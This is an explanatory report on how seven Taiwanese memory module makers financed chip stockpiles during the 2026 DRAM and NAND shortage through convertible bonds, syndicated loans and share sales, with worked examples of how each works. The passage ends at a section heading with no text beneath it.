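# Taiwanese memory module makers' borrowing to stock chips in the 2026 shortage

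## What memory module makers do and why chips ran short in 2026

Memory module makers buy finished memory chips, mount them on small circuit boards and sell the result as computer memory, solid-state drives, memory cards and USB drives. They own no chip factories. Taiwan has a cluster of them, and by May 2026 seven had raised or planned to raise money from banks and investors to buy chips that had become scarce and were rising steeply in price. The sums totaled more than NT$28 billion (about $880 million, at roughly 32 New Taiwan dollars to the US dollar), according to Tom's Hardware's *Record-high pricing pushes SSD and memory makers to borrow $880 million*, which drew on a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times.

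The chips are of two kinds, DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM is a computer's working memory. It holds the programs and data in use, and it is fast but loses everything when the power goes off. DDR4 and DDR5 are its two current generations for PCs and servers. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power, so it is used for storage in phones, memory cards and solid-state drives (SSDs). A factory for either kind costs many billions of dollars, and few companies make these chips. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States took about 90% of the world's DRAM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, based on the market shares in TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce is a Taipei research firm that surveys memory prices and supplies most of the price figures in this field.

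A chipmaker such as Samsung makes hundreds of DDR5 memory chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer up, seals each chip in a protective package and tests it. A module maker buys the chips and solders them to a circuit board. Eight chips of 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes, each make a 16-gigabyte memory module. The module maker tests the module, puts a brand on it and ships it to an online shop, a PC builder or a manufacturer of industrial equipment. Module makers build SSDs in much the same way, using NAND chips and a controller chip that keeps track of where the data are. Some also buy NAND by the wafer and pay a contractor to cut and package it.

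Chips account for most of the cost of a module. *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü on the Taiwanese maker TeamGroup, put the contract price of that 16-gigabit chip at about $8.70 in October 2025, so the eight cost about $70 before assembly. TeamGroup's gross margin for 2025 was 14.26%, according to Han and Hsiao's *Memory makers Team Group and Apacer post record profits*, meaning that nearly NT$86 of every NT$100 in sales went on making or buying the goods sold.

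Module makers can expand assembly quickly. TeamGroup was running its lines round the clock in 2026, planned to add two more that year, and had doubled its testing capacity within a few months, according to UDN's *十銓法說會／總座：記憶體短期只見漲價或持平 2027年前難見跌價*, a Chinese-language account of an investor meeting. Its worst bottleneck inside the factory was staff for the test lines, but chips were harder to get.

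### The seven companies

Taiwan's memory module makers are small by world standards. Kingston, a private American company, took 66% of the $13.3 billion in revenue that went to independent DRAM module makers in 2024, and the runner-up took only 5%, according to ChannelLife Australia's *Kingston tops global DRAM market with USD $13.3 billion revenue* (2025).

Adata was that runner-up and is the largest of the seven Taiwanese companies. It had revenue of NT$53.0 billion in 2025, about 61% of it from DRAM products and 27% from SSDs, Taiwan News reported. It is best known for its consumer and gaming brands. TeamGroup, with revenue of NT$20.4 billion, became known for gaming memory, but corporate buyers supplied 64.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 24.6% a year earlier, according to Sözcü. Silicon Power sells SSDs, memory cards and USB drives, mostly to consumers. Its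 planned NT$500 million bond was the smallest fundraising plan of the group in the May report.

The other four focus more on industrial customers. Innodisk makes SSDs and memory for factory machines and other industrial computers, and its revenue was NT$14.3 billion in 2025, according to Innodisk's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Apacer's revenue that year was NT$11.1 billion. It also concentrates on industrial buyers and has partners in India do some of its manufacturing, according to TrendForce's *Tight Upstream Supply and Restocking Drive 2024 DRAM Module Revenue Growth* (2025). Transcend sells mainly to European and American companies that build memory into their own equipment. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone was NT$13.6 billion, a company record, according to TrendForce's *Taiwanese module maker Transcend Reportedly Sees 40–50% DDR5 Price surge in Q2* (2026).

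GoldKey sells memory modules and SSDs to system integrators (firms that assemble computer systems for other businesses), industrial PC makers and, under the Neo Forza brand, gamers. Hsu's *New Listed Company*, a profile for the Taiwan Stock Exchange, credits it with skill at grading chips and tight stock control. Stock Analysis' *Goldkey Technology Revenue* (2026) lists revenue of NT$7.7 billion in 2025 and 77 employees. That is NT$100 million per employee, which implies that most of the value of GoldKey's products comes from what it buys from suppliers.

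### How they buy

Memory chips have a contract price and a spot price. A producer and a regular buyer agree on the contract price, which holds until their next round of talks. The spot price is the day-to-day price outside such agreements, in a market where producers, distributors, brokers, computer makers and module makers all buy and sell. TrendForce's price service publishes both. According to DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center*, the service updates the main spot prices three times a day, chiefly from actual trades. It asks buyers and producers for their contract prices, but because each deal is confidential, it releases only the high, low and average, monthly for most chips and quarterly for some.

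Spot prices move sooner and further than contract prices, on a small volume of trade. In autumn 2025, the spot price of one common DDR5 chip had roughly quadrupled since the start of September while trading volume fell, and TrendForce advised its readers to watch contract prices instead. DRAM still cost more on the spot market than under contract in March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026). When spot prices are higher, a place on a producer's delivery list is worth money because companies left off the list must pay the spot price or go without chips.

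Contract prices also began to change more often. Producers used to sign annual supply contracts, but during the shortage they pushed buyers towards quarterly ones, according to Korean press reports that TrendForce (2026) summarised.

Transcend buys almost only from producers and stays out of the spot market. According to the reporter 洪 in Taiwan's Liberty Times, Transcend's chairman, Peter Shu, told investors in April 2026 that this lets the company avoid second-rate, grey-market and downgraded chips, and that its purchase prices change monthly or quarterly instead of daily. Shu added that Transcend does not want to rely on speculative gains.

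Transcend's supply was cut even though it bought directly from chip producers. According to a notice to its customers that began circulating in December 2025, Samsung and SanDisk had sharply reduced the company's supply, and costs had risen by 50% to 100% in the previous week. Han and Strom report in *Transcend warns memory supply tightness to last 3-5 months amid market turmoil* that Transcend said the text came from its sales team and was not the company's official position. By April, Shu was giving investors a similar account, saying that the producers were meeting only a very small part of demand and that Transcend had to choose which customers to supply.

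TeamGroup buys 28% to 30% of its chips from Samsung, mostly through distributors. A distributor buys in bulk from the producer and resells to companies whose orders the producer would rather not handle individually, adding its own margin to the producer's price. The buyer's supply depends on how much the producer sells to the distributor and how the distributor divides that among its customers. Even so, TeamGroup's general manager, Gerry Chen, told investors that the company was doing relatively well for a module maker, because it had dealt with the producers for years and still received a share of chips each month, UDN reported. Chen said the issue was no longer the price of chips but whether buyers could get them at all. Neither Chen nor Shu claimed to be getting enough chips, though both had reason to reassure shareholders.

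Some buyers try to secure supply further ahead with long-term agreements, which run for several quarters or years. Biwin, a Chinese module maker, signed one in June 2026 that fixes both the quantity and the price of $1.86 billion worth of flash chips over two years, which is more than Biwin sells in a year, Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. Other agreements fix the quantity but leave the price open. But Shu conceded that Transcend's agreements could not guarantee full delivery in such a severe shortage.

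The largest supply agreements are with other buyers, such as cloud companies. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have signed deals that typically run for five years, according to the Korean newspaper Money Today (2026). By September 2026, DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese trade paper, put the share of producers' capacity under long-term agreements at 50% to 70%. Module makers cannot bid on capacity that cloud companies have reserved this way. Gerry Chen made this point about TeamGroup, which is not a party to those contracts but is affected by how much supply they leave each month.

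### Who gets chips first

Producers ration chips by profit and order size. In October 2025, Adata's chairman, Simon Chen, said that AI servers come first, followed by general-purpose servers, PCs and smartphone brands, while everyone else competes for the remainder. Han reports in *Historic memory shortages across DRAM, NAND, SSD, HDD, says Adata chairman* that Chen also said module makers used to compete with one another for chips and now had to compete with cloud companies whose orders are many times larger.

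In the second quarter of 2026, DRAM producers cut shipments to both PC manufacturers and module makers, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). NAND wafers, which module makers buy for cards and USB drives, became the producers' lowest priority. But the shortage also brought module makers some sales. According to the same survey, PC manufacturers that got too few chips from the producers had to buy some of the rest from module makers at higher prices. Several large cloud companies also asked Adata for long-term supply, which Simon Chen called "a rare occurrence" in a briefing that the Taipei Times (2026) covered.

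A module maker can do little to raise its priority with chip producers. Simon Chen has said that money alone does not guarantee access to chips, and Adata, which buys mostly from producers directly, attributes its inventory growth partly to its alliances with suppliers. But a company needs cash to accept an allocation when a producer offers one. Tom's Hardware describes borrowing to stockpile chips as one of the few options these companies have.

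### Why supply tightened

The shortage worsened suddenly in August 2025, according to Simon Chen, or in September, according to Shu. Simon Chen says that by October, producers that normally kept two to three months of safety stock had only two or three weeks' worth.

Demand from AI data centres is the main cause of the shortage. The processors in AI servers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor. HBM takes up more wafer capacity than standard DRAM, so each wafer a producer moves to it leaves less memory for other buyers. As AI companies went from mostly training models to running them for users, cloud companies also began building out general-purpose servers as well as specialised AI ones. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) describes how they then bought more types of memory, including ordinary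 server modules of many sizes, which draw on the same factories as PC memory.

Flash memory then ran short too. North American cloud companies sharply increased their orders for enterprise SSDs, the high-performance drives used in servers, from late 2025. At the same time, NAND flash producers were converting some of their lines to DRAM because it earned more, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). A shortage of hard disks made the flash shortage worse, since some customers who could not get disks bought SSDs instead.

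Producers could not build new factories in time to relieve the shortage. Shu cited Samsung's estimate that a plant takes at least two years to build, and said that some key machines arrive a year and a half after they are ordered. Simon Chen said it takes at least two and a half years to get from the start of construction to production. In the meantime, producers can get more memory out of existing plants by upgrading the manufacturing process, and TrendForce expected most of 2026's growth in DRAM output to come from such upgrades.

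### Prices in the first half of 2026

At the start of January TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, to rise by 55–60% in the first quarter. On 2 February it raised that forecast to 90–95% and its NAND forecast from 33–38% to 55–60%. It later put the actual rise for conventional DRAM at 93–98%, slightly above the revised forecast. For the second quarter it forecast further rises of 58–63% for conventional DRAM and 70–75% for NAND.

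These increases compound. If the second-quarter forecast held, DRAM that cost NT$100 under contract at the end of 2025 cost between NT$305 and NT$323 by the middle of 2026. DRAM industry revenue rose by 59.5% in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). That fits a price rise of about that size, although revenue also depends on volume and includes HBM. Individual buyers could pay less than the average. Transcend reported an increase of 40% to 50% for its DDR5 in the second quarter.

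A module maker has to pay for chips, hold them, turn them into products and wait for customers to pay. The money tied up in this process, its working capital, grows with chip prices even if the company sells no more modules than before. Transcend's record sales in early 2026 came mainly from higher prices and little from higher volume. The company had not borrowed from a bank for 17 years. In April, Shu told investors that building up stock was starting to strain its funds and that it would raise money within six months.

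## Who raised how much, from the May report to November 2026

The NT$28 billion in the May report is the sum of nine deals by seven companies. *記憶體景氣旺 模組廠搶籌資充實營運資金*, which 聯合新聞網 (UDN) carried on 17 May, has the same total and separates completed deals from planned ones. Seven of the nine deals were convertible bonds, which holders may exchange for the company's shares at a set price. The other two were syndicated loans, in which several banks lend under one agreement and the company may borrow up to a set limit.

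**The May report, company by company (NT$ billion)**

| Company | Convertible bonds | Syndicated loans | Total | Status in mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adata | 2.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | Completed |
| GoldKey | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | Completed |
| TeamGroup | 2.0 | – | 2.0 | Completed |
| Apacer | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | Completed |
| Innodisk | 3.0 | – | 3.0 | Planned |
| Transcend | 3.0 | – | 3.0 | Planned |
| Silicon Power | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | Planned |
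| **All seven** | **13.0** | **15.0** | **28.0** | **21.5 completed, 6.5 planned** |

The listed deals add up to exactly NT$28.0 billion, but the press wrote "more than" NT$28 billion, probably because Adata also planned to sell 30 million new shares in a private placement, to buyers of its choice. The May reports included no value for that plan. At NT$290 a share, the price Adata set for a different share sale in September, the placement would raise NT$8.7 billion.

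By mid-May the companies had received less cash than the headline figure suggests. Only the NT$6.5 billion from the four completed bonds had certainly reached them. Three other bonds were still only planned, and the NT$15 billion in loans was the most Adata and GoldKey could draw.

The money was only partly for chips. 聯合新聞網 reported that the companies wanted working capital, partly to buy materials and partly because their sales had jumped. Higher sales alone tie up more money in customers' unpaid bills. The Tom's Hardware headline, which described companies borrowing "just to afford buying chips", left out the second reason.

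Some later reports left GoldKey out. Maruccia's *RAM makers are taking on massive debt*, published by TechSpot, attributed the $880 million to six companies, excluding GoldKey, but gave GoldKey's NT$4.5 billion in the next paragraph. Those six account for NT$23.5 billion, or about $735 million. The subheading was less accurate still. It said Adata, Apacer and TeamGroup alone had raised over $880 million, when their completed deals were worth NT$17 billion, about $530 million. TechSpot corrected the article on 19 May, but the correction covered memory prices, revenue growth and framing taken from translated reports, and did not mention the fundraising sums.

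GoldKey is important to include because, among the companies that had completed deals, it had raised by far the most for its size. Its NT$4.5 billion equaled 58% of its 2025 revenue, compared with 26% for Adata, 10% for TeamGroup and 9% for Apacer. However, 2025 revenue is a low base because sales were growing so fast. 聯合新聞網 reported that GoldKey, Innodisk and Transcend had each sold more in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

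Other Taiwanese memory companies were raising money on a similar scale. 周 (2026), in *AI缺料浪潮下的記憶體籌資賽 從罷工危機到記憶體族群*, described a year of bond and share sales by companies ranging from chip producers to module makers, and called it historically rare. Phison, which designs controller chips for SSDs, sold one convertible bond in Taiwan and another overseas. The overseas bond was worth $800 million, or about NT$25.6 billion, nearly as much as all nine deals in the May report combined. Winbond, which makes memory chips in its own factories, sold a $750 million bond overseas.

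### The bonds that were still plans

Transcend's board had approved its bond on 7 May, ten days before the UDN report. The board capped the face value at NT$3 billion, left the final amount to an auction and said the money was for working capital (Transcend, 2026). The provisional minimum bid was 102% of face value, so a full sale would raise at least NT$3.06 billion.

Shu had announced this fundraising to investors in April. On 8 May, Shu said that the bond would be the company's first in ten years and that Transcend still had no bank loans, according to NOWnews' *創見董座看記憶體缺貨還要2年！睽違10年募資30億資金全力搶貨*. Transcend had about NT$20 billion in cash, nearly seven times the size of the planned bond. Shu wanted some of the proceeds for buying chips, but Transcend did not need to borrow to pay for them.

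Shu expected to complete the formalities at the first board meeting after the shareholders' meeting in July, so the sale would take place in the second half of the year at the earliest. It is unclear whether the sale, Innodisk's NT$3 billion bond and Silicon Power's NT$500 million bond went ahead, or how much each raised. All three count as plans here, and they total NT$6.5 billion.

TeamGroup had already completed its NT$2 billion bond when its board approved a convertible bond of up to NT$3 billion on 17 June, mainly to repay bank loans (Team Group, 2026). It is not clear whether the company has sold the new bond.

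The bond's stated purpose, repaying bank loans, matters more than its amount. The May report listed no loan for TeamGroup, so the company must have owed banks money that the NT$28 billion total left out. Other module makers may also have had loans that it left out, since a company can borrow from a single bank without arranging a syndicate. The total therefore covers large, publicly announced deals and is a poor measure of how much the seven companies owed. Repaying a loan with a bond adds no debt by itself, but it can help a company buy chips later if the bank is willing to lend the money again.

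### GoldKey's loan in July

Han (2026) reported on 21 July, in *Goldkey secures NT$3.6 billion loan to expand AI server memory business*, that GoldKey had signed a three-year syndicated loan of NT$3.6 billion. GoldKey wanted the money for larger stocks, materials and working capital as it prepared to sell more high-end server memory modules in the second half of the year.

GoldKey's NT$3.6 billion loan in the July report may be a second loan or a larger version of the NT$3 billion one in the May report. Taiwanese banks often enlarge a syndicated loan while arranging it. Adata sought NT$10 billion in early 2026 and signed for NT$12 billion, which is 20% more. GoldKey's July figure is also 20% higher than its May figure, so NT$3 billion could have been the amount it first asked for. But 聯合新聞網 listed the NT$3 billion loan as completed in May, two months before the July report.

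If the July loan replaced or enlarged the earlier one, GoldKey's bond and loan together came to NT$5.1 billion. If it was a second loan, the bond and both loans came to NT$8.1 billion, more than the company's 2025 revenue. If GoldKey had not yet signed the first loan in May, the completed part of the May total was actually NT$18.5 billion.

### Adata's share sale in September

Adata sold new shares in September and let members of the public enter a lottery to buy them at NT$290 each, about a quarter below the market price, according to 唐 (2026), in *威剛現增打7.3折！抽中1張現賺10.8萬*. The May report had described a private placement, in which the company picks the buyers and they cannot freely resell their shares for three years.

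So the September sale was separate from the planned placement. It may have replaced the placement, since both raise money that Adata never has to repay, but the company may still have planned to carry out the placement as well. Adding both to Adata's fundraising total would risk counting the same need for money twice.

### Adata's NT$30 billion loan in November

On 24 November Adata signed a NT$30 billion syndicated loan with nine financial institutions, 聯合新聞網's *科技業聯貸爆發 臺銀、一銀主辦威剛300億元永續指標連結聯貸完成* reported. The loan was larger than the May total and two and a half times as large as Adata's previous one, signed on 26 March.

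The two loans also had different purposes. The March loan was for working capital, according to 聯合新聞網's *威剛120億元永續聯貸案超額認購2.1倍 獲台銀等10家銀行支持*. The November loan was for working capital and for repaying Adata's existing debts to banks and other financial institutions. Adata had also borrowed for these two purposes well before the shortage, with a NT$10 billion syndicated loan in May 2024, according to 任's *《金融》臺銀等主辦威剛聯貸100億元完成簽約 超額認購2.4倍*.

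How much Adata can now borrow depends on how much of the loan goes to old debt, and reports on the signing don't include that figure. If the new loan replaced the March one, Adata's borrowing limit rose by NT$18 billion. If the 2024 loan was still open and the new loan replaced that too, the limit rose by only NT$8 billion. If the new loan replaced neither and instead repaid smaller loans from individual banks, the full NT$30 billion came on top of the existing syndicated loans.

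Some of the new borrowing probably replaced earlier loans, because many of the lenders were the same. Nine of the ten banks in the March loan had also taken part in 2024, and all four banks that arranged the November loan were in the March group. Banks that are already owed a large sum by one customer often prefer to fold it into a new agreement, although neither Adata nor the banks have said that this happened.

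A new loan that repays old debt can also finance chips, if the company used the old debt to buy them. Adata had NT$30 billion of chips in stock at the end of February, its chairman, Simon Chen, told the Taipei Times. By the third quarter its stock had passed NT$50 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *威剛看好記憶體需求成長充實資金 聯貸備300億銀彈*. Most of that increase came before the November loan, so Adata had already funded it in other ways, such as earlier loans, profits, the share sale or credit from suppliers. Part of the NT$30 billion loan may therefore refinance chips it already held, leaving the rest for purchases in 2027.

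The table below adds the July and November loans to the deals completed by mid-May. It counts loans at their full limits and leaves out share sales and any bonds not confirmed as sold.

**Completed bonds and signed loans (NT$ billion)**

| Company | Mid-May 2026 | End of November, if the new loans replaced those in the May report | End of November, if the new loans came on top |
|---|---|---|---|
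| Adata | 14.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| GoldKey | 4.5 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| TeamGroup | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Apacer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **21.5** | **40.1** | **55.1** |
| Adata's share | 65% | 80% | 80% |

On either assumption, Adata's share rose from about two-thirds to four-fifths. Even if Transcend, Innodisk, Silicon Power and TeamGroup sold their planned bonds in full, Adata would account for roughly two-thirds of the total, compared with half of the seven companies' NT$28 billion in May.

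## How the loans, convertible bonds and share sales work

A module maker that needs cash to buy chips can borrow from banks, issue convertible bonds or sell new shares. These differ in what the company owes afterwards, and so in who loses money if chip prices fall before it sells the chips.

### Syndicated loans

When a company wants to borrow more than any one bank will lend it, it appoints a lead bank. The lead bank, usually for a fee, negotiates the terms and invites other banks to take a share of the loan. A managing bank, often the same one, then passes the company's requests for money to the other lenders, collects interest and repayments, and checks that the company meets the loan's conditions.

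The state-owned Bank of Taiwan did both jobs for Adata's March loan. First Bank and Mega Bank helped arrange the loan and seven more banks joined as lenders, according to 聯合新聞網's *太搶手 臺銀等10家銀行與威剛科技120億元永續連結聯貸案完成*. Adata sought NT$10 billion, the ten banks offered NT$21 billion, and Adata signed for NT$12 billion, so each bank could lend, on average, 57% of what it had offered.

Banks were just as eager to lend to Adata in May 2024, well before the shortage, and to WT Microelectronics, a large chip distributor, in June 2026, although 聯合新聞網 presented this demand as a vote of confidence in Adata. The 2024 figures below come from 聯合新聞網's *威剛科技與臺銀等11家銀行完成100億元聯貸案簽約*, and WT's come from the lead bank's announcement, 臺灣銀行 (2026).

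**Bank demand for three syndicated loans (NT$ billion)**

| Borrower | Sought | Offered | Signed | Offered as a multiple of sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adata, May 2024 | 7.5 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Adata, March 2026 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 12.0 | 2.1 |
| WT Microelectronics, June 2026 | 36.0 | 79.6 | 43.0 | 2.2 |

Banks that expect the lead bank to scale back their offers have a reason to offer more than they want to lend. The banks also had money to lend. Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan manufacturing demand rises as bank property loans decline* that property lending was shrinking while manufacturers borrowed more. The March figure is therefore weak evidence that bankers had studied memory prices and found them encouraging.

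The company draws on the loan when it needs to pay for chips and owes interest only on the amount drawn, though banks commonly charge a small fee on the rest. Many working-capital loans are also revolving, meaning the company can repay what it drew and borrow it again. This suits a business that buys chips in January and sells them as modules in April.

Suppose a module maker borrows NT$100 million from banks to buy chips and sells the finished modules for NT$130 million. It repays the banks and keeps what is left after assembly costs and interest. If memory prices drop and the modules bring in only NT$80 million, it still owes NT$100 million and has to find the other NT$20 million and the interest elsewhere. The company's shareholders bear that loss, and the banks lose money only if the company cannot pay.

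Adata's loans are for "medium-term" working capital, which Taiwanese banking law defines as more than one year and up to seven. GoldKey's three-year loan falls within that range. The announcements of Adata's two loans in 2026 left out the exact term and interest rate, but mentioned a rate discount that depends on Adata's greenhouse gas emissions and similar measures, which are unrelated to memory prices.

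The announcements also left out any financial conditions, but syndicated loans in Taiwan usually have some. The borrower typically has to keep its current assets (cash, inventory and customers' unpaid bills) above the debts it must pay within a year, and its profit well above its interest bill. Banks also tend to cap total liabilities as a percentage of shareholders' equity, which is the book value of the company's assets minus its liabilities.

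Falling chip prices can push a company over such a cap even if it borrows nothing more. For example, a company might have NT$10 billion of assets, including NT$6 billion of chips, with NT$6 billion of liabilities and NT$4 billion of equity. Its liabilities are 150% of its equity. If it has to write its chips down by a quarter, its assets shrink by NT$1.5 billion. Its liabilities stay the same, so its equity falls by the same NT$1.5 billion (ignoring tax), to NT$2.5 billion. Its liabilities are then 240% of its equity, which would break a loan agreement that caps the ratio at 200%.

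Banks often overlook a breach in return for a fee or a higher rate. But they can also refuse to let the company borrow more or demand early repayment, and the company might then have to sell chips in a hurry while prices are falling. 周 adds that bank loans become more expensive when interest rates rise and that the borrower needs enough collateral. If the collateral is stock, it also loses value when chip prices fall.

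### Convertible bonds

The holder of a convertible bond can exchange it for a number of shares equal to its face value divided by the conversion price, which the company sets when it issues the bond. A holder who never converts gets the face value back in cash at the end of the bond's term.

A NT$100,000 bond with a conversion price of NT$300 can be converted into 333 shares. If the share trades at NT$450, those shares are worth about NT$150,000, so the holder will want to convert. The company then no longer owes the debt and keeps the cash. If the share trades at NT$200, the 333 shares are worth NT$66,600, so the holder waits and asks for the NT$100,000 instead.

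A fall in memory prices would probably lower a module maker's share price too, since investors would expect lower profits and write-downs. Bondholders would then not convert their bonds into shares, and the company would still owe the debt when it could least afford to repay it. Share prices can also drop well before profits do. Adata's share stood at about NT$282 on 3 December, 46% below its 52-week high of NT$525, according to 鉅亨網's *威剛 3260*. Nine days earlier, 聯合新聞網 had reported record profits for the company's first nine months. Memory prices may not explain the fall in Adata's shares, but it shows that record profits don't guarantee that bondholders will want shares.

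#### What the filings show

Listed companies in Taiwan publish the terms of their bonds on the Market Observation Post System, the official disclosure website. Transcend planned a three-year bond and Team Group a five-year one, both with a 0% coupon, so the companies would pay no regular interest. Both are unsecured, so holders have no claim on particular assets such as the chips. Both boards left the conversion price and early-repayment rights to be announced later.

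GoldKey set its conversion price at NT$129.9 on 24 April, according to Neo-Force (2026), a filing under another of the company's English names. The price was 5% above the share's average close of NT$123.7 over the previous five trading days. A NT$100,000 bond would convert into 769 shares, and if holders converted all NT$1.5 billion of the bonds, GoldKey would issue about 11.5 million new shares.

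Apacer's bond came to market in the same month. Apacer (2026) appointed one bank to collect investors' payments and another to hold the money.

Phison and Asus, the computer maker, both set their conversion prices much further above the market than GoldKey, which set its price 5% above. Phison's overseas bond, which it sold to pay for chips, has two halves with conversion prices 25% and 30% above the share price, according to 魏 (2026), in *群聯因應購料 完成海外CB8億美元募資*. Asus set its conversion price 40% above, according to 聯合新聞網's *華碩宣布20億美元ECB完成訂價 轉換價1,384.6元溢價4成* (2026). The higher the conversion price, the fewer shares the company gives up for the same money. GoldKey's lower percentage doesn't necessarily make its bond more expensive for the company, because the percentages leave out what investors pay for the bond. In an auction like the one Transcend planned, bidders can pay more than face value,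 and the company keeps the difference.

Bonds with a 0% coupon can still differ in cost, because the issuer may repay more or less than it received. Asus has to repay its holders nearly 109% of face value at maturity after five years, a yield of 1.7% a year. Phison's bond has a yield of minus 0.25%, so an investor who never converts gets back slightly less than they put in. The same could happen with Transcend's bond, where an investor who paid the minimum bid of 102% and got 100% back three years later would lose about 0.7% a year. Investors accept this because they might end up with shares worth far more.

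The conversion price can change after the bonds are sold. A cash dividend reduces the value of each share by taking money out of the company, so bond terms usually compensate holders by lowering the conversion price. Phison (2026) announced such an adjustment to one of its Taiwanese bonds in June.

#### Early repayment

Many convertible bonds let the company repay early, which is useful after its share price has risen. Many also let the holder demand early repayment, which is useful after the price has fallen.

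On 30 March, ESMT, a Taiwanese designer of memory chips, used its right to redeem its NT$1 billion bond at face value, giving holders until 10 April to convert (ESMT, 2026). The conversion price was NT$83.6, so on 2 January, when the share price was NT$129.5, NT$100,000 of bonds could be converted into shares worth about NT$155,000. But holders had converted almost none of their bonds by then, according to ESMT's *The Status of the First Domestic Unsecured Convertible Corporate Bonds* (2026). They had little reason to hurry, because while they held the bonds they could gain from any further rise in the share price and would still get their money back if it collapsed.

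ESMT reported that by 18 March its share price had reached NT$213.5 and only NT$189.4 million of the bond was left. At that price, a NT$100,000 bond could be converted into shares worth about NT$255,000, so holders who missed the April deadline would have lost more than half the value of their holding. ESMT could clear the debt more than six months before it was due without spending much cash. Issuers of Taiwanese convertible bonds can usually redeem them early only once the share has traded at least 30% above the conversion price for 30 trading days, or when less than a tenth of the issue is left.

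A module maker with a large inventory should worry about the holder's right to sell the bond back early. 倚強科技, a Taiwanese technology company outside the memory module business, sold a three-year bond in August that holders may sell back to it after two years with a yield of 1% a year, or about NT$102,000 for each NT$100,000 bond, according to 聯合新聞網's *倚強科6億元可轉債啟動競拍 8月10日至12日投標*. Holders won't use this right if the share price is above the conversion price. If it is well below, most probably will, and the company will have to repay them in cash a year early. If TeamGroup's final terms include a similar right, it could have to repay its five-year bond after two or three years.

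### Share sales

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money or pay interest on it, and it can skip dividends in a bad year. But its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company, which is called dilution.

Adata sold 20 million new shares at NT$290 each, raising NT$5.8 billion to repay bank loans, according to NOWnews' *威剛抽籤來了！29萬申購「現賺9.5萬」 中籤報酬逾3成*. It offered 75% of the shares to existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings, 15% to staff and 10% to the public. Adata announced the price in September and took public applications from 2 to 6 October.

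Adata has about 356 million shares, so it had about 336 million before the sale. Someone who owned 1% of the company and bought none of the new shares now owns 0.94%, and is entitled to 5.6% less of any future profit or dividend. However, Adata also pays less interest because it repaid loans.

The discount also costs existing shareholders money. At 唐's reference price of NT$384.5 for the old shares, the company was worth about NT$129.2 billion before the sale and NT$135.0 billion with the new cash. That total comes to about NT$379 for each of the 356 million shares, so a shareholder who bought no new shares lost roughly NT$5 a share, or 1.4%. Shareholders who bought their full allotment got three-quarters of that back through the discounted new shares, and the remaining quarter went to staff and the public.

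The public part drew 317,686 applicants for 1,700 lots of 1,000 shares, according to 聯合新聞網's *威剛辦增資逾31萬人搶抽 估中籤率0.54%、抽中可賺7.6萬*. A winner who could sell at the price on the first day of applications stood to make about NT$95,000. Applicants paid NT$70 in fees and postage, plus the money for the shares, which losers got back. Most people would apply on those terms whatever they thought of DRAM, so the number of applicants is not a sign of enthusiasm for memory.

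By 3 December the shares were trading at NT$282, so winners who had kept theirs had a small loss on the NT$290 they had paid. Adata kept the NT$5.8 billion from the sale and did not have to repay any of it.

### Comparing the costs, and why companies mixed the three

The table compares three ways of raising NT$100,000 for three years. It assumes an illustrative bank rate of 2.5% a year and ignores dividends and fees. The convertible bond is the one in the example above, with no coupon and a conversion price of NT$300. The new shares sell at Adata's price of NT$290.

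| Share price after three years | Bank loan | Convertible bond | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT$450 | Company pays NT$107,500 | Holder gets shares worth about NT$150,000 | Buyer has shares worth about NT$155,000 |
| NT$200 | Company pays NT$107,500 | Company pays NT$100,000 | Buyer has shares worth about NT$69,000; company pays nothing |

If memory prices rise, the loan is by far the cheapest option for existing shareholders, because the banks receive only interest. The convertible bond costs shareholders more than the loan once the share price passes about NT$322. If memory prices fall, selling new shares is cheapest, because the buyers bear part of the loss. Managers certain that prices would rise would therefore borrow everything from banks, and those who feared a fall would sell shares while investors were still keen to buy.

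In practice companies can't choose so freely. Banks supply the largest sums (the limit on Adata's March loan was six times the size of its convertible bond), but they lend against equity and collateral, and a company eventually runs out of both. Selling shares makes room for more loans. If liabilities are capped at 200% of equity, NT$5.8 billion of new equity supports another NT$11.6 billion of liabilities. Adata repaid bank loans with the proceeds of its share sale and within weeks signed for NT$30 billion of new ones. The November loan would improve its financial structure and support further growth, according to 聯合新聞網's *威剛300億元永續聯貸案簽約 9家金融機構超額認購*. Improving the structure could mean replacing debts due within a year with medium-term ones.

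Convertible bonds are a compromise between loans and share sales. 周 points to their very low initial cost and the delay before any dilution. If TeamGroup sells the full NT$3 billion and repays loans that cost 2.5%, it saves NT$75 million a year in interest and may not have to repay the principal until 2031. It also avoids issuing shares at a discount now. But if the shares do badly, it faces a large repayment later.

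Convertible bonds and share sales work best when the share price is high, which for a memory company is usually when memory prices are high. A company that waits until it needs the money may have to issue more shares to raise the same amount. If Adata had sold shares at the same discount to its 3 December share price, it would have had to issue about 27 million shares instead of 20 million to raise NT$5.8 billion.

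## The case for borrowing to build stock

Adata earned NT$32.6 billion for its shareholders in the first nine months of 2026, more than in the previous 25 years combined, according to 聯合新聞網's *威剛前三季EPS 101.47元 董座陳立白：明年DRAM缺貨會更嚴重*. Less than four weeks after announcing that profit, it signed for NT$30 billion of bank credit. The module makers say they borrow because, when chip prices rise quickly, a company has to spend most of its profit replacing the chips it has just sold.

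### Why record profits did not supply the cash

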